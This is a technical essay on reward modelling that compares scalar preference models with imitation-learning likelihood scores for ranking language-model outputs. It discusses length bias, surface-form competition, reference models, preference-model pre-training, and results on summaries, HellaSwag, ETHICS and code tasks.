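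In one example, an eight-token step that begins "But again" has an average log-probability of −2.15 per token, while a 67-token step with the same opening averages −0.41. The first token has a low log-probability in both steps (−6.69 and −5.48), but it lowers the average by about 0.6 in the short step and by less than 0.1 in the long one. This explains only part of the gap, because the rest of the long step is also easier to predict. Without the first tokens, the averages would be about −1.51 and −0.33.

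Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. One left the first token of every step out of the mean, and the other estimated the effect of these tokens by regression and subtracted it. Models trained on the data selected this way were about 6.3% and 9.1% more accurate on average, respectively, than those trained on data chosen by the best earlier log-probability method. This is good evidence that selecting by the plain mean partly favored the wrong property, although the experiment tested the choice of training data, not the ranking of preference pairs.

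A token's position also affects its probability. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that average log-probabilities rise by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth, which favours longer responses when the score is a mean over tokens. It also reports high probabilities for common openings such as "To solve this problem", so a conventional first sentence can raise a response's score.

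A reference model can cancel much of this, because a phrase to which both models assign the same probability adds nothing to the difference. But if a stock phrase appears more often in the preferred outputs than in the pool, fine-tuning makes it more probable than it was under the reference. The phrase then raises the score of any output that includes it, good or bad.

### Several wordings for one meaning

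A language model divides an answer's probability among all the ways of phrasing it. If a correct answer has 50 equally likely wordings, each gets a fiftieth of that probability, which lowers its log-probability by 3.9 nats. A wrong answer that people nearly always phrase the same way loses almost nothing this way.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named the problem and showed how it affects multiple-choice questions. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is equally valid but not listed, so "Whirlpool bath" gets little and can lose to a common wrong option such as "Puddle".

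They corrected for this with a variant of mutual information. Their language models gave poor estimates of P(y), the probability of an answer with no context at all, and Holtzman and colleagues found that these estimates "vary wildly". They therefore replaced the question with a short phrase typical of the task:

S_domain(y) = ln P(y | x) − ln P(y | x_domain)

For one set of common-sense questions, x_domain was "? the answer is:". If "Whirlpool bath" is rare both after the question and after this phrase, its rarity cancels out. The variant had the best or equal-best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on model size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% with the sum, 43.8% with the mean and 58.0% with this variant.

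To check whether competing wordings caused the problem, the researchers reversed a test about causes and effects. The original test asks which of two causes best completes "The bar closed because". The reversed version puts each cause first and measures the probability of the same ending, that the bar closed, so different wordings no longer compete. All the formulas then gave identical results, and the plain sum did about as well as the corrected score did on the original test. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but the score stayed at about −12 in the reversed version.

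The correction can also remove useful information. On HellaSwag, the largest GPT-3 model scored 57.6% with the sum, 77.2% with the mean and 53.5% with the corrected score. Many of the wrong endings there are strange whatever comes before them, so the log-probability of an ending without the scene, which the correction subtracts, can help to identify the right one. Using that log-probability alone, the model picked the right ending 43.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

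Holtzman and colleagues also suggest a reason the mean often works. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so an answer's token count roughly indicates how improbable the answer is without context. Dividing by length may then act a little like subtracting that improbability. This is only a rough substitute, since two answers of the same length get the same correction even if one uses common wording and the other uses rare wording.

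Listing the options in the prompt is another way to reduce competition between wordings. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this moved nearly all of the models' probability onto the listed options, but accuracy did not always improve, so competing wordings cannot be the only source of error. The competition is more severe in summaries and dialogue, because a paragraph can express the same content in an enormous number of ways.

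### When subtracting a reference helps

The previous section showed that a perfectly trained imitation model gives each output a probability of 2μ(y)w(y), so the base frequency μ(y) affects its score along with the win rate w(y). Subtracting the log-probability from a reference model, here written r(y), gives

S_ref(y) = ln w(y) + ln 2 + ln [μ(y) / r(y)]

The last term disappears if the reference model gives outputs the same probabilities as the pool the pairs came from, and the score then ranks outputs exactly by win rate. Otherwise the last term is an error, and subtracting the reference model's log-probability helps only if this error distorts the ranking less than the base frequency did.

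A poor reference model can make the ranking much worse. In the earlier example with three outputs, the imitation model's probabilities were 0.60 for a, 0.36 for b and 0.04 for c, and the true order was b, a, c. Suppose a reference model gives the outputs probabilities of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02. The ratios are then 1.03, 0.90 and 2.0, which give the order c, a, b. Every pair is in the wrong order, whereas the plain likelihood score misranked only a and b.

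Long outputs need an especially accurate reference. If labellers are right 75% of the time, quality contributes at most 1.1 nats to the score. A reference that is consistently off by 0.05 nats per token on one style of writing adds an error of 5 nats over 100 tokens, several times the contribution from quality.

Developers usually take the model before fine-tuning as the reference, which is a good choice when that model also generated the outputs in the pairs. The code experiment by Askell and colleagues comes close to this case, because they generated the functions with pretrained code models of the same size as the ranking models. Subtracting the reference log-probability could help there even though the task is binary. A correct function in an unusual style has a low log-probability under both models, so most of the penalty for its style would cancel.

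The model before fine-tuning is a worse reference when the pool contains text by people or by other models. The summarisation dataset includes many summaries written by models, and no single model necessarily matches the mixture. A model that has only been pretrained is a particularly doubtful reference for dialogue, since it may not answer questions at all. Subtracting its log-probability then mostly rewards outputs for looking like an assistant's reply, which both good and bad replies do.

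The derivation suggests a better reference, which is a second copy of the model fine-tuned with the ordinary next-token loss on all the outputs in the pool, including the rejected ones. At the lowest possible loss, this copy would reproduce μ(y). Training it requires no labels, but it requires a sample of the worse outputs, so good examples alone are no longer enough. Both models would also have to be accurate enough that their errors don't outweigh the small effect of quality. DPO avoids this requirement by training the difference in log-probability directly on labelled pairs, so the fine-tuned model can learn to compensate for a reference that does not match the pool.

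## The scalar preference model and how the comparison was set up

A scalar preference model gives each text a single score, so it needs no formula for combining token probabilities. Askell and colleagues trained such models at seven sizes and compared them with imitation models on nine tasks.

### One score per text

At every token, a language model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from the text so far. Its normal output layer converts the hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A scalar head instead multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds the products to get one score, r. Askell and colleagues take the score at the final token, because only that hidden state depends on the whole text.

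In their largest model the hidden state has 8,192 numbers, so the head needs only about that many weights, compared with 52 billion parameters in the rest of the model. Training only the head, however, gives a less accurate preference model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained preference models on 400,000 pairs, starting from an open model with 2 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 72.1% when they trained the whole model and 63.8% when they froze the model and trained only a head.

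### The pairwise loss

For each preference pair, the loss is

L = ln(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

Writing Δ for the gap r_good − r_bad, this equals −ln P, where

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, gives the probability P that a labeller prefers the better text. The table lists P and the loss for several gaps. The last column lists 1 − P, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens.

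| Gap Δ | Probability P | Loss | Pressure to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model orders wrongly or can't yet separate. A correctly ordered pair with a gap of 4 has almost no further effect. Elo chess ratings use the same formula on another scale, where one unit of r equals about 174 points.

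One can check these probabilities by grouping held-out pairs by their gap and counting how often the model orders them correctly. Askell and colleagues found that the probabilities closely matched the observed accuracy on summaries for every model except the smallest. Anthropic repeated the check with the same seven model sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The match was very good for models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, but models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

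However, score gaps may not add up. If a scores 2 above b and b scores 2 above c, the scores imply that labellers prefer a to c 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues would expect the actual figure to be lower, because a single scale can't represent every pattern of preferences.

### Why common outputs gain no advantage

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and Bai and colleagues subtract each model's average score on a fixed set of texts before they compare models.

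The same property keeps base frequency out of the ranking. Suppose labellers prefer one output to another with probability p. Averaged over many labels, the loss for that pair is

−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

This expression is lowest when P equals p. If the two outputs are common in the pool, the pair appears more often in training, which multiplies the expression by a larger number but does not change the value of P that minimizes it. In imitation learning, by contrast, the loss is lowest when the model gives each output the probability 2μ(y)w(y), so the solution depends on the output's base frequency.

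In the earlier example with three outputs, a makes up 60% of the pool and b and c 20% each. This time the labellers make mistakes, preferring b to a 73% of the time, a to c 73% of the time, and b to c 88% of the time. The ideal preference model then assigns scores of 1 to b, 0 to a and −1 to c (plus any constant), which is the right order. The ideal imitation model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to a, 0.29 to b and 0.11 to c, so it ranks the mediocre output first. If a made up 90% of the pool, the preference scores would stay the same, but a would become twelve times as probable as b under the imitation model.

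The pairwise loss raises a mediocre output's score when the output wins a comparison and lowers the score when the output loses, so the score ends up somewhere in the middle.

The argument assumes plenty of data and preferences that fit a single scale. If the preferences don't fit, the scores are a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that appear often in the data. If labellers never make mistakes, a wider gap between the scores always fits the data better, so the scores can keep moving apart in the right order. The score has no sum over tokens that would penalise length, but the model can still learn to reward length if labellers usually prefer longer texts.

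### Binary tasks in the same form

Askell and colleagues used this loss for right-or-wrong tasks as well. If a context C has a correct label A and an incorrect label B, they build the pair

C:A > C:B

where the colon means that the label follows the context. For a story about someone who steals from a friend, the story followed by "Bad" would be the better text, and the same story followed by "Good" the worse one. The imitation model trains only on C:A.

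They concede that the pairwise loss is "clearly not the most natural loss function" for some of these tasks. To judge correctness, one could train the model to predict whether each answer is right or, for multiple choice, to maximise the probability of the right option among all the options. They kept the pairwise loss because they were mainly interested in preference modelling, and because a single architecture let them study transfer between binary and ranked data.

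OpenAI had used the more direct loss two months earlier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which trained a model to output the probability that a solution to a grade-school problem is correct. A verifier that predicted after every token learned more slowly at first but ended up better than one that predicted only at the final token, which soon showed signs of overfitting. Scoring at the final token may therefore understate what a scalar head can do on binary tasks, although Cobbe and colleagues had only about 7,500 training problems.

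When the labels are single tokens, the two methods are also closer than they look. Let z_A and z_B be the raw scores that the language model's output layer gives to the two labels before it converts them into probabilities. Once the model has learned to put nearly all its probability on these two tokens, the imitation loss is

−ln P(A | C) = ln(1 + exp(z_B − z_A))

This is the pairwise loss with z in place of r. The wrong label never appears in the imitation data, but raising the probability of the right label has to lower that of the wrong one. Imitation learning therefore compares the two answers almost as directly as preference modelling does. This doesn't hold for whole summaries or functions, because raising the probability of one output lowers the total probability of an enormous number of alternatives, not of one specific competitor.

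### Seven models and nine tasks

Both methods started from the same seven pretrained language models, which had 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each had trained on 400 billion tokens, about a tenth of them Python code. For the code task, the researchers used versions that had trained on another 100 billion tokens of Python. They left the largest model out of this task because generating its samples took too much computation.

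Six of the tasks are binary and three are ranked. Five come from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements.

| Task | Type | Better text | Worse text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Correctness | Binary | Function that passes its tests | Function for the same description that fails |
| Lambada | Binary | Passage with its correct last word | Passage with a wrong word sampled from a model |
| Commonsense Morality | Binary | Action with the right verdict on whether it is acceptable | Same action, wrong verdict |
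| Deontology | Binary | Statement with the right verdict on whether it is reasonable, given people's duties | Same statement, wrong verdict |
| Justice | Binary | Statement with the right verdict on whether it is reasonable, given impartiality and desert | Same statement, wrong verdict |
| Virtue | Binary | Scenario and trait, with the right verdict on whether the character shows it | Same scenario and trait, wrong verdict |
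| Learn to Summarize | Ranked | Summary that a labeller preferred | Other summary of the same post |
| HellaSwag | Ranked | Most sensible ending of a scene | Another ending |
| Utilitarianism | Ranked | More pleasant of two similar scenarios | Less pleasant one |

For Code Correctness, the researchers collected about 500,000 functions from public repositories, kept only the signature and description of each, and had models write new versions. Both functions in every pair are model-written, so a preference model could not succeed by telling human code from machine code. In HellaSwag, only the wrong endings are machine-written, so a preference model that trains on them may learn to spot machine text. An imitation model has no chance to learn this because it does not train on the wrong endings.

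The measure of success also varies by task. On summaries, it is pairwise accuracy. On code and Lambada, the researchers generated 100 answers per problem and estimated how often the top-ranked answer in a sample would be correct. On Justice, Deontology and Virtue, a model gets credit only if it answers every item in a group correctly. A five-point lead therefore does not mean the same thing on every task, and averages across tasks are only a rough summary.

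Both methods use the same starting models and the same good outputs, but they differ in training data, loss and read-out all at once. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) later compared the two read-outs under the same pairwise loss.

The binary tasks also mostly compare shorter outputs than the ranked tasks do. Four of the six binary tasks compare verdicts on the same text, and Lambada compares single words. All three ranked tasks compare whole sentences or passages, where differences in wording affect likelihood much more. Code Correctness is the only binary task with long outputs, so it is the most useful of the six for judging whether right-or-wrong grading explains the result.

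### Marking where the text ends

Askell and colleagues add a special token to the end of every text and read the score there. This improved accuracy on summaries, with and without the extra training stage described below. In their main account of the method, they say only that the token sometimes helps.

They suggest two reasons. A few final words can reverse the meaning of a text, as when a glowing review ends with "or so the advert claimed", so the model needs a signal that the text is complete. The token also lets the model score the text at a single point, instead of having to produce a sensible score everywhere the text might end. Bai and colleagues kept the token in their later models.

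### Training on public votes first

Human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues added a stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, which they call preference model pre-training. It uses millions of pairs from public websites:

- 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, ranked by votes and by whether the questioner accepted them
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads that differ only in the last comment, ranked by votes
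- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism

With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, this stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still gained, but less. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern at a larger scale, with 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. On one test, which uses well-written responses that contain errors or miss the question, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 7,000 pairs scored 86.6% with the extra stage and 78.9% without it. With 800,000 fine-tuning pairs, the scores were 85.7% and 83.4%.

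The pairwise loss alone worked badly at this stage. Askell and colleagues pre-trained models on Reddit pairs with different losses, then fine-tuned them all in the same way on summaries or HellaSwag. The pairwise loss alone helped while fine-tuning data were scarce, but eventually did worse than skipping the stage. The imitation loss alone made almost no difference. The best results came from adding the two with equal weight:

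L_total = L_pairwise + L_imitation

The imitation loss here is the ordinary next-token loss on the good text, including its prompt. Training with this loss alone brought no gain, so extra training on text prediction can't explain the improvement.

They hypothesize that pairwise training by itself tends to pick up "trivial" features, such as length or the frequency of certain tokens, which predict votes on Reddit but not the quality of a summary. Training the model to predict the good text as well would force it to keep richer information about language in its hidden states. They did not test this directly.

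*WorldPM* provides some evidence for the part about length. Early in training, the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more training, accuracy rose on the pairs with shorter preferred answers and held steady on the others. The model's choices also tracked length more closely than people's votes did. But these models were trained with the pairwise loss alone, so more data and larger models can reduce the dependence on length without an imitation loss.

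Yang and colleagues explain the benefit of the combined loss differently. A new scalar head starts with random weights, and training it can distort useful features the language model already has. They kept the original output layer alongside the scalar head and trained it on the chosen outputs during fine-tuning, with a slightly modified imitation loss. With 400,000 pairs, this raised accuracy on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 73.4% to 79.8%, but accuracy on pairs like the training data rose only from 72.1% to 73.2%. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy on the unfamiliar test rose more, from 70.3% to 78.7%.

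The gains from the combined loss were largest where the test differed from the training data, which is good support for using it. Both explanations predict that pattern, so it doesn't decide between them. Cobbe and colleagues also found that adding a language-modelling loss improved their verifiers, so the benefit extends to a binary task. Imitation learning ranks outputs less well on ranked tasks, but a preference model evidently learns something from the imitation loss that it doesn't learn from comparisons alone.

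### Why binary data transferred better

The researchers also converted the public rankings into binary data. Each ranked pair A > B became two new pairs:

- GOOD:A > BAD:A
- BAD:B > GOOD:B

The two texts in each new pair differ only in the label at the start, so the model has to learn which label suits a text but never has to score A above B. After fine-tuning, models pre-trained on the binary version were on average about 5% more accurate with 500 pairs and 2% more accurate with 5,000, although the gain varied a lot between tasks.

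This surprised some of the researchers because fine-tuning also uses ranked comparisons on several of the tasks. Their explanation is that a model pre-trained on rankings has to unlearn them when the new task ranks texts differently. For example, an answer that wins votes on Stack Exchange for being thorough might make a poor summary. Binary pre-training can teach the model to recognise relevant features without teaching it a strict order.

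They tested the idea on artificial data, using a random ranking of the 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ. Each text was one combination repeated several times, and the better text in a pair was the one whose combination ranked higher. They pre-trained models on altered versions of the ranking, made with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and then fine-tuned them on the original. They pre-trained another model on binary labels that marked the top half of the original ranking as good and the bottom half as bad.

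The more swaps the ranking had, the more fine-tuning data the model needed, and pre-training on a heavily scrambled ranking was worse than no pre-training. Binary pre-training did about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled ranking. Askell and colleagues concluded that binary pre-training is a safe compromise when nobody knows how well the public ranking matches the final task.

The test confirms that a wrong ranking can be hard to unlearn, but it favours the binary data. Its good and bad labels came from the original ranking, so they were all correct for the final task, whereas the scrambled rankings contained errors. With real data, the binary labels and the ranking come from the same votes, so any mismatch with the final task affects both. A fairer test would have converted the scrambled rankings into binary labels too. *WorldPM* doesn't resolve the question, because its pairs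 rank one answer above another by votes and have no good or bad labels.

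## Results on ranked tasks

The preference model ranked outputs more accurately than the imitation model on all three ranked tasks (summaries, HellaSwag and Utilitarianism). Askell and colleagues published these results as curves over model size, without tables of values, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their exact values. They write that preference modelling scales far better on HellaSwag, but for the other two tasks they say only that the preference model did better. They suggest further work because their conclusion rests on a handful of datasets.

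### Summaries

Askell and colleagues shuffled the pairs of Reddit summaries and split them into 64,000 for training and 29,000 for testing. On the test pairs, the preference model performed far better than the imitation model, which ranked the summaries by mean log-probability per token.

The total of 93,000 pairs exceeds the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues report for their dataset, probably because it includes the evaluation comparisons they released with the dataset. Their labellers often compared several summaries of the same post. If the data was shuffled by pair rather than by post, some test summaries had already appeared in training. Both methods could benefit from that, but only the preference model had also learned which summaries the labellers rejected.

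### How often likelihood agreed with labellers

A year earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had measured how well several scores predict which summary a labeller will choose. The scores included the log-probability under a model fine-tuned on summaries people wrote of their own posts, and the output of a scalar preference model trained on comparisons. They took both summaries in each pair from the same model to keep differences between summary writers from affecting the result. The table gives the agreement with labellers for the 6.7-billion-parameter versions.

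| Summaries compared | Another labeller | Preference model | Log-probability | Choosing the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, by a 1.3B imitation-trained model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 61.9% | 54.4% |
| Reddit, by a 6.7B imitation-trained model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, by a 6.7B feedback-trained model | 60.4% | 62.3% | 47.3% | 55.8% |
| News, by a 6.7B imitation-trained model | 66.9% | 66.5% | 47.6% | 62.4% |

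The preference model agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with one another, even on news articles, which it had not trained on. Log-probability agreed with labellers less often than the preference model did, by 9 to 19 percentage points. In three of the four rows, choosing the longer summary would have worked better than using log-probability. The two figures below 50% are within two standard errors of 50%, so they are consistent with guessing.

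Length accounts for some of the failure. Log-probability was higher for the shorter summary in 64% to 74% of pairs, while labellers tended to prefer the longer one. Summing log-probabilities over tokens would produce this bias, and if the score was computed that way, averaging instead might have closed part of the gap. The preference model has the opposite bias, towards longer summaries. When people edited summaries to improve them, it scored the edited version higher 89% of the time if the edit lengthened the summary, but only about two thirds of the time if the edit shortened it. Other people preferred the shorter edits about 76% of the time. The model had still learned more than length, since it scored the original higher 97% of the time when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary.

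Increasing model size from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters raised the preference model's agreement with labellers on all four sets, by 2 to 5 points. Agreement for log-probability rose 3 points on the first set and 2 on the last, but fell slightly on the other two. In a separate test with models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, each doubling of model size added about 1.8 points to the preference model's accuracy, and each doubling of the training data added about 1.1.

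The two imitation-trained models also ranked the summaries very similarly, though one was five times the size of the other. Their log-probabilities agreed on 87% to 93% of pairs, whereas the small and large preference models agreed on only 71% to 79%. Size may have had little effect on the ranking by likelihood because likelihood mostly measures how common a wording is, which the smaller model already estimates well.

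These figures don't apply directly to the comparison by Askell and colleagues. The older model imitated what the posts' authors wrote, not the summaries that labellers preferred, and the test pairs in the later experiment mix summaries from several sources. The figures are also six years old. A brief search found no measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how accurately a model trained only by imitation ranks pairs from a current preference dataset, though one may well exist. The nearest recent result is Sood and Savelka's test of models trained only on correct answers, which used multiple-choice questions instead of human preferences between free-form replies.

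### Too little data or too many mediocre examples

Askell and colleagues explain the gap on ranked tasks by saying that imitation learning must either train on little data or imitate mediocre work. Their experiment did the latter, since it trained on the better summary of every pair, even when both were poor. Stiennon and colleagues considered fine-tuning on a comparable quantity of high-quality human summaries but decided that collecting them would cost too much. Neither experiment therefore shows how well an imitation model would rank summaries after training only on excellent ones.

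The idealised derivation for ranked outputs supports part of this explanation, because mediocre summaries enter the training data and stricter selection gives quality more weight. Zhang and Ranganath similarly find that improvement in the outputs a model writes depends partly on how strict the filter is. They also prove that this training cannot reach the highest possible win rate if the model gives probability to more than two outputs.

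But according to the derivation, base frequency is more to blame than mediocre examples. If labellers pick the better summary 75% of the time, quality changes the difference in log-probability between two summaries by at most 1.1 nats. Suppose differences in wording are unrelated to quality and have a standard deviation of 10 nats. Wording alone would then put half the pairs in the right order. The extra 1.1 nats can correct the order of a pair only if the wording favours the worse summary by less than that, which happens in about 4% of cases. Even for pairs of the best and the worst summary, accuracy would reach only about 54%, or 59% with a standard deviation of 5 nats.

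These standard deviations are assumptions, and averaging over tokens changes the calculation somewhat, but the result is close to what Stiennon and colleagues measured for a model not trained on labellers' choices. If the derivation is roughly right, training on the preferred summaries would have added only a few points.

It also suggests why the preference model's lead can grow with size. A larger imitation model gets closer to its ideal ranking, but that ranking still includes the base frequency. A preference model's ideal ranking is the labellers' own, so extra capacity brings it closer to the right answer. This can't continue indefinitely, because labellers agree on only about 70% of such pairs.

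### HellaSwag and its machine-written endings

The scenes in HellaSwag come from video captions or articles on the how-to website WikiHow. Askell and colleagues measured success by multiple-choice accuracy, and the preference model's advantage grew strongly with size.

Each HellaSwag question has four choices, one right and three wrong, so guessing scores 25%, according to *HellaSwag*, the paper that introduced the dataset (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). Askell and colleagues write that there are three choices, and may have counted only the wrong endings. The slip doesn't affect how the pairs work, but it matters when reading the accuracy curves, because a score of 50% is well above chance.

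The trade-off between scarce and mediocre data hardly applies here. The right ending is the one that actually followed in the source, so the imitation model is never trained on a second-best answer. Every question has a right ending, so training on right endings alone excludes no questions. The imitation model still ranked endings less accurately, so something else must explain the gap on this task.

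One can also doubt that the task is ranked. Askell and colleagues argue that the desired ending is only the most sensible of those offered, not uniquely correct, but the dataset's creators worked hard to make the other endings plainly wrong. Crowd workers rated how realistic the endings were, and the researchers replaced machine-written ones that seemed realistic. Afterwards, the majority vote of five people picked the right ending 95.6% of the time. More recently, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had a language model examine all 10,042 validation questions and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators. The model found more than one acceptable ending in 8.0% of questions.

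HellaSwag is doubtful evidence about ranked tasks because its pairs also resemble those of a binary task. Moving it to the binary group would leave only two ranked tasks, and the binary group would then include a task with a large gain from preference modelling.

The main objection is that the preference model may have won by recognising machine-generated text, since the first GPT, an early language model, wrote every wrong ending. Zellers and colleagues anticipated this problem. They repeatedly trained a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, to separate real endings from generated ones, and replaced the generated endings that it easily spotted. The filter worked imperfectly on the two-sentence WikiHow endings, where the classifier still picked the real one about 40% of the time. It also removed only what BERT could detect. A model with 52 billion parameters might notice much more,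 which would explain why the preference model's lead grew with size. Larger models' better understanding of the scenes could also explain that growth.

Results on SWAG, the dataset's predecessor, make the suspicion more credible. After fine-tuning, BERT chose the right ending 86.7% of the time, and 74.8% of the time when it was trained and tested on the endings without the scene. About four fifths of its advantage over guessing therefore required no knowledge of the scene. Training on SWAG also transferred badly to HellaSwag, where BERT scored only 34.6% although the two tasks are nearly the same.

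Askell and colleagues found further evidence in a different experiment. For their extra training stage on public votes, they made a version of the Reddit pairs in which a language model had written the worse comment. This version helped significantly more than pairs of human comments on HellaSwag and somewhat more on summaries, while the results on ETHICS were mixed. They suspect that it has an advantage on tasks that contain machine-written text, where practice at telling human from machine writing evidently carries over.

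The imitation model can also exploit flaws in the endings, because a clumsy sentence tends to have a low probability. Chizhov and colleagues tested this with models that had not been trained to spot wrong endings, removing the scene and ranking the endings by mean log-probability. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters still scored 47%, compared with 62% on the full questions. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 62% without the scene and 84% with it.

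Bad grammar is probably a smaller part of this than it first appears. The audit found language errors in 24.1% of right endings and in 68.6% of the sets of three wrong endings. If errors occur independently, about 32% of individual wrong endings have one. Implausible content is a stronger clue, as 85.1% of questions have a wrong ending with an absurd construction, such as "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Language models often assign high probability to repeated text, so a likelihood score may penalise this ending only mildly, whereas a preference model can learn from the training pairs that repetition marks a wrong answer.

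Length also handicaps ranking by likelihood. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise. Chizhov and colleagues separately found that the correct ending is the longest in only 23% of questions, about the rate expected by chance. Favoring long endings therefore doesn't help overall, and training on pairs discourages it.

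HellaSwag is therefore good evidence that seeing wrong answers helps a model reject similar ones, but much weaker evidence that this help depends on the task being ranked.

### Utilitarianism

On the Utilitarianism task from ETHICS, the preference model was significantly better than imitation learning at picking the more pleasant of two similar scenarios. Askell and colleagues plot this comparison only for the easier of the two test sets. ETHICS contains no machine-written text, so the suspicion about HellaSwag does not apply to this result.

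The likelihood score is hard to use for ranking scenarios by pleasantness, because a scenario's probability has no fixed relation to how pleasant it is. "I missed the last train, and a stranger in a vintage sports car drove me home" is more pleasant than "I missed the last train and had to walk home", but far less predictable. A scenario in which a meteorite hit the station would be both improbable and unpleasant. Fine-tuning on pleasant scenarios should make cheerful words somewhat more likely, which may help a little, but it can't easily outweigh the difference in probability between ordinary events and strange ones.

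Some of the chosen scenarios are also likely to be unpleasant. A sprained ankle is better than a broken leg, so an imitation model may have to train on the sprained ankle as an example of good output. The explanation about mediocre examples therefore fits this task better than it fits HellaSwag.

It is unclear how the researchers applied their prompt mask here, because a scenario does not divide naturally into a prompt and a response, and they give no special rule for this task. If the whole scenario counted as the response, the mask had no effect. If the two scenarios shared an opening and the mask covered it, the model trained only on the part that made one more pleasant, which would have been considerably easier to learn.

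Utilitarianism also differs in format from the other four ETHICS tasks. The imitation model has to compare the probabilities of two descriptions, whereas in the other tasks it only has to predict a short verdict. One could remove this difference by putting both scenarios in the prompt, asking which is more pleasant, and training the imitation model to answer "first" or "second". Its loss would then be almost the same as the pairwise loss. If the preference model's lead disappeared, the format would explain the original result better than the distinction between ranked and binary tasks does.

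## Results on binary tasks

On the six binary tasks, the preference model ranked outputs about as accurately as the imitation model, and both improved similarly with model size. As with the ranked tasks, Askell and colleagues published curves without tables of values, so the remaining differences can't be measured precisely. The similar accuracy has a simple mathematical explanation when the answer is a single word or label, but code requires a different explanation.

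### Ranking a hundred versions of a function

For Code Correctness, the researchers used Python functions whose existing tests executed at least half of their lines. Each code model wrote eight new versions of every function, and the researchers ran the tests on each version. They then trained the imitation model on the versions that passed and the preference model on pairs of passing and failing versions.

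A function supplies a pair only if at least one attempt passes and at least one fails. If a model passes 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, eight attempts include both a pass and a failure for 57% of functions. At a pass rate of 1%, this drops to 8%. The smallest models therefore had far fewer functions to learn from than the 500,000 in the dataset.

To test the rankers, the researchers generated 100 further versions of each held-out function. They ranked these by the imitation model's mean log-probability per token and, separately, by the preference model's score. In each comparison, models of the same size wrote the training and test functions and did the ranking.

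The measure, acc@k, is the chance that the top-ranked of k samples is correct. One could estimate it by repeatedly drawing k of the 100 versions and checking the best-ranked one, but there is an exact formula. Number the N samples from best-ranked to worst, and let cᵢ be 1 if sample i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

acc@k = Σ cᵢ × C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. There are C(N, k) possible groups of k samples. Sample i comes top in a group only if the other k − 1 members all rank below it, and there are N − i samples to choose those from.

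Suppose a ranker puts four samples in the order right, wrong, right, wrong, and k is 2. Of the six possible groups of two, the first sample ranks highest in three and the third sample in one, so acc@2 is 3/6 + 1/6 = 0.67. A perfect ranker would put both right samples first and score 0.83, because one of the six groups contains only wrong samples. Picking at random would score 0.5 on average, and the worst order would score 0.17.

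The result on a test set is the average over all functions. All rankers get the same score on a function if all or none of its samples pass. On other functions, acc@k can shrink a difference between rankers. With k = 2, only groups of one right and one wrong sample can separate them, and at a pass rate of 10% these make up about 18% of groups. A ten-point lead in pairwise accuracy would then be a lead of 1.8 points in acc@2. Larger groups are more sensitive to the ranking, but a small gap on code is still not directly comparable with a gap on summaries, which was measured by pairwise accuracy.

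Askell and colleagues conclude that preference modelling does not improve very significantly on imitation learning here. It is not entirely clear which model produced the log-probabilities they plotted. According to one caption, it was "the same model" that generated the samples, but according to the main text, it was the imitation model. The main text is probably right, because the same caption calls the two methods imitation learning and preference modelling. If the plotted scores did come from the generator, a model with no fine-tuning on correct functions would have matched the preference model, which would be more surprising.

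### The missing last word

The task in Lambada is to predict the last word of a passage. The researchers trained the imitation model on the correct words. For the preference model, they sampled answers from models of various sizes and formed at most two pairs of correct and incorrect words per passage. At test time they ranked 100 sampled answers per passage and counted the passage as wrong if none of the samples was correct. The two methods again performed about equally well.

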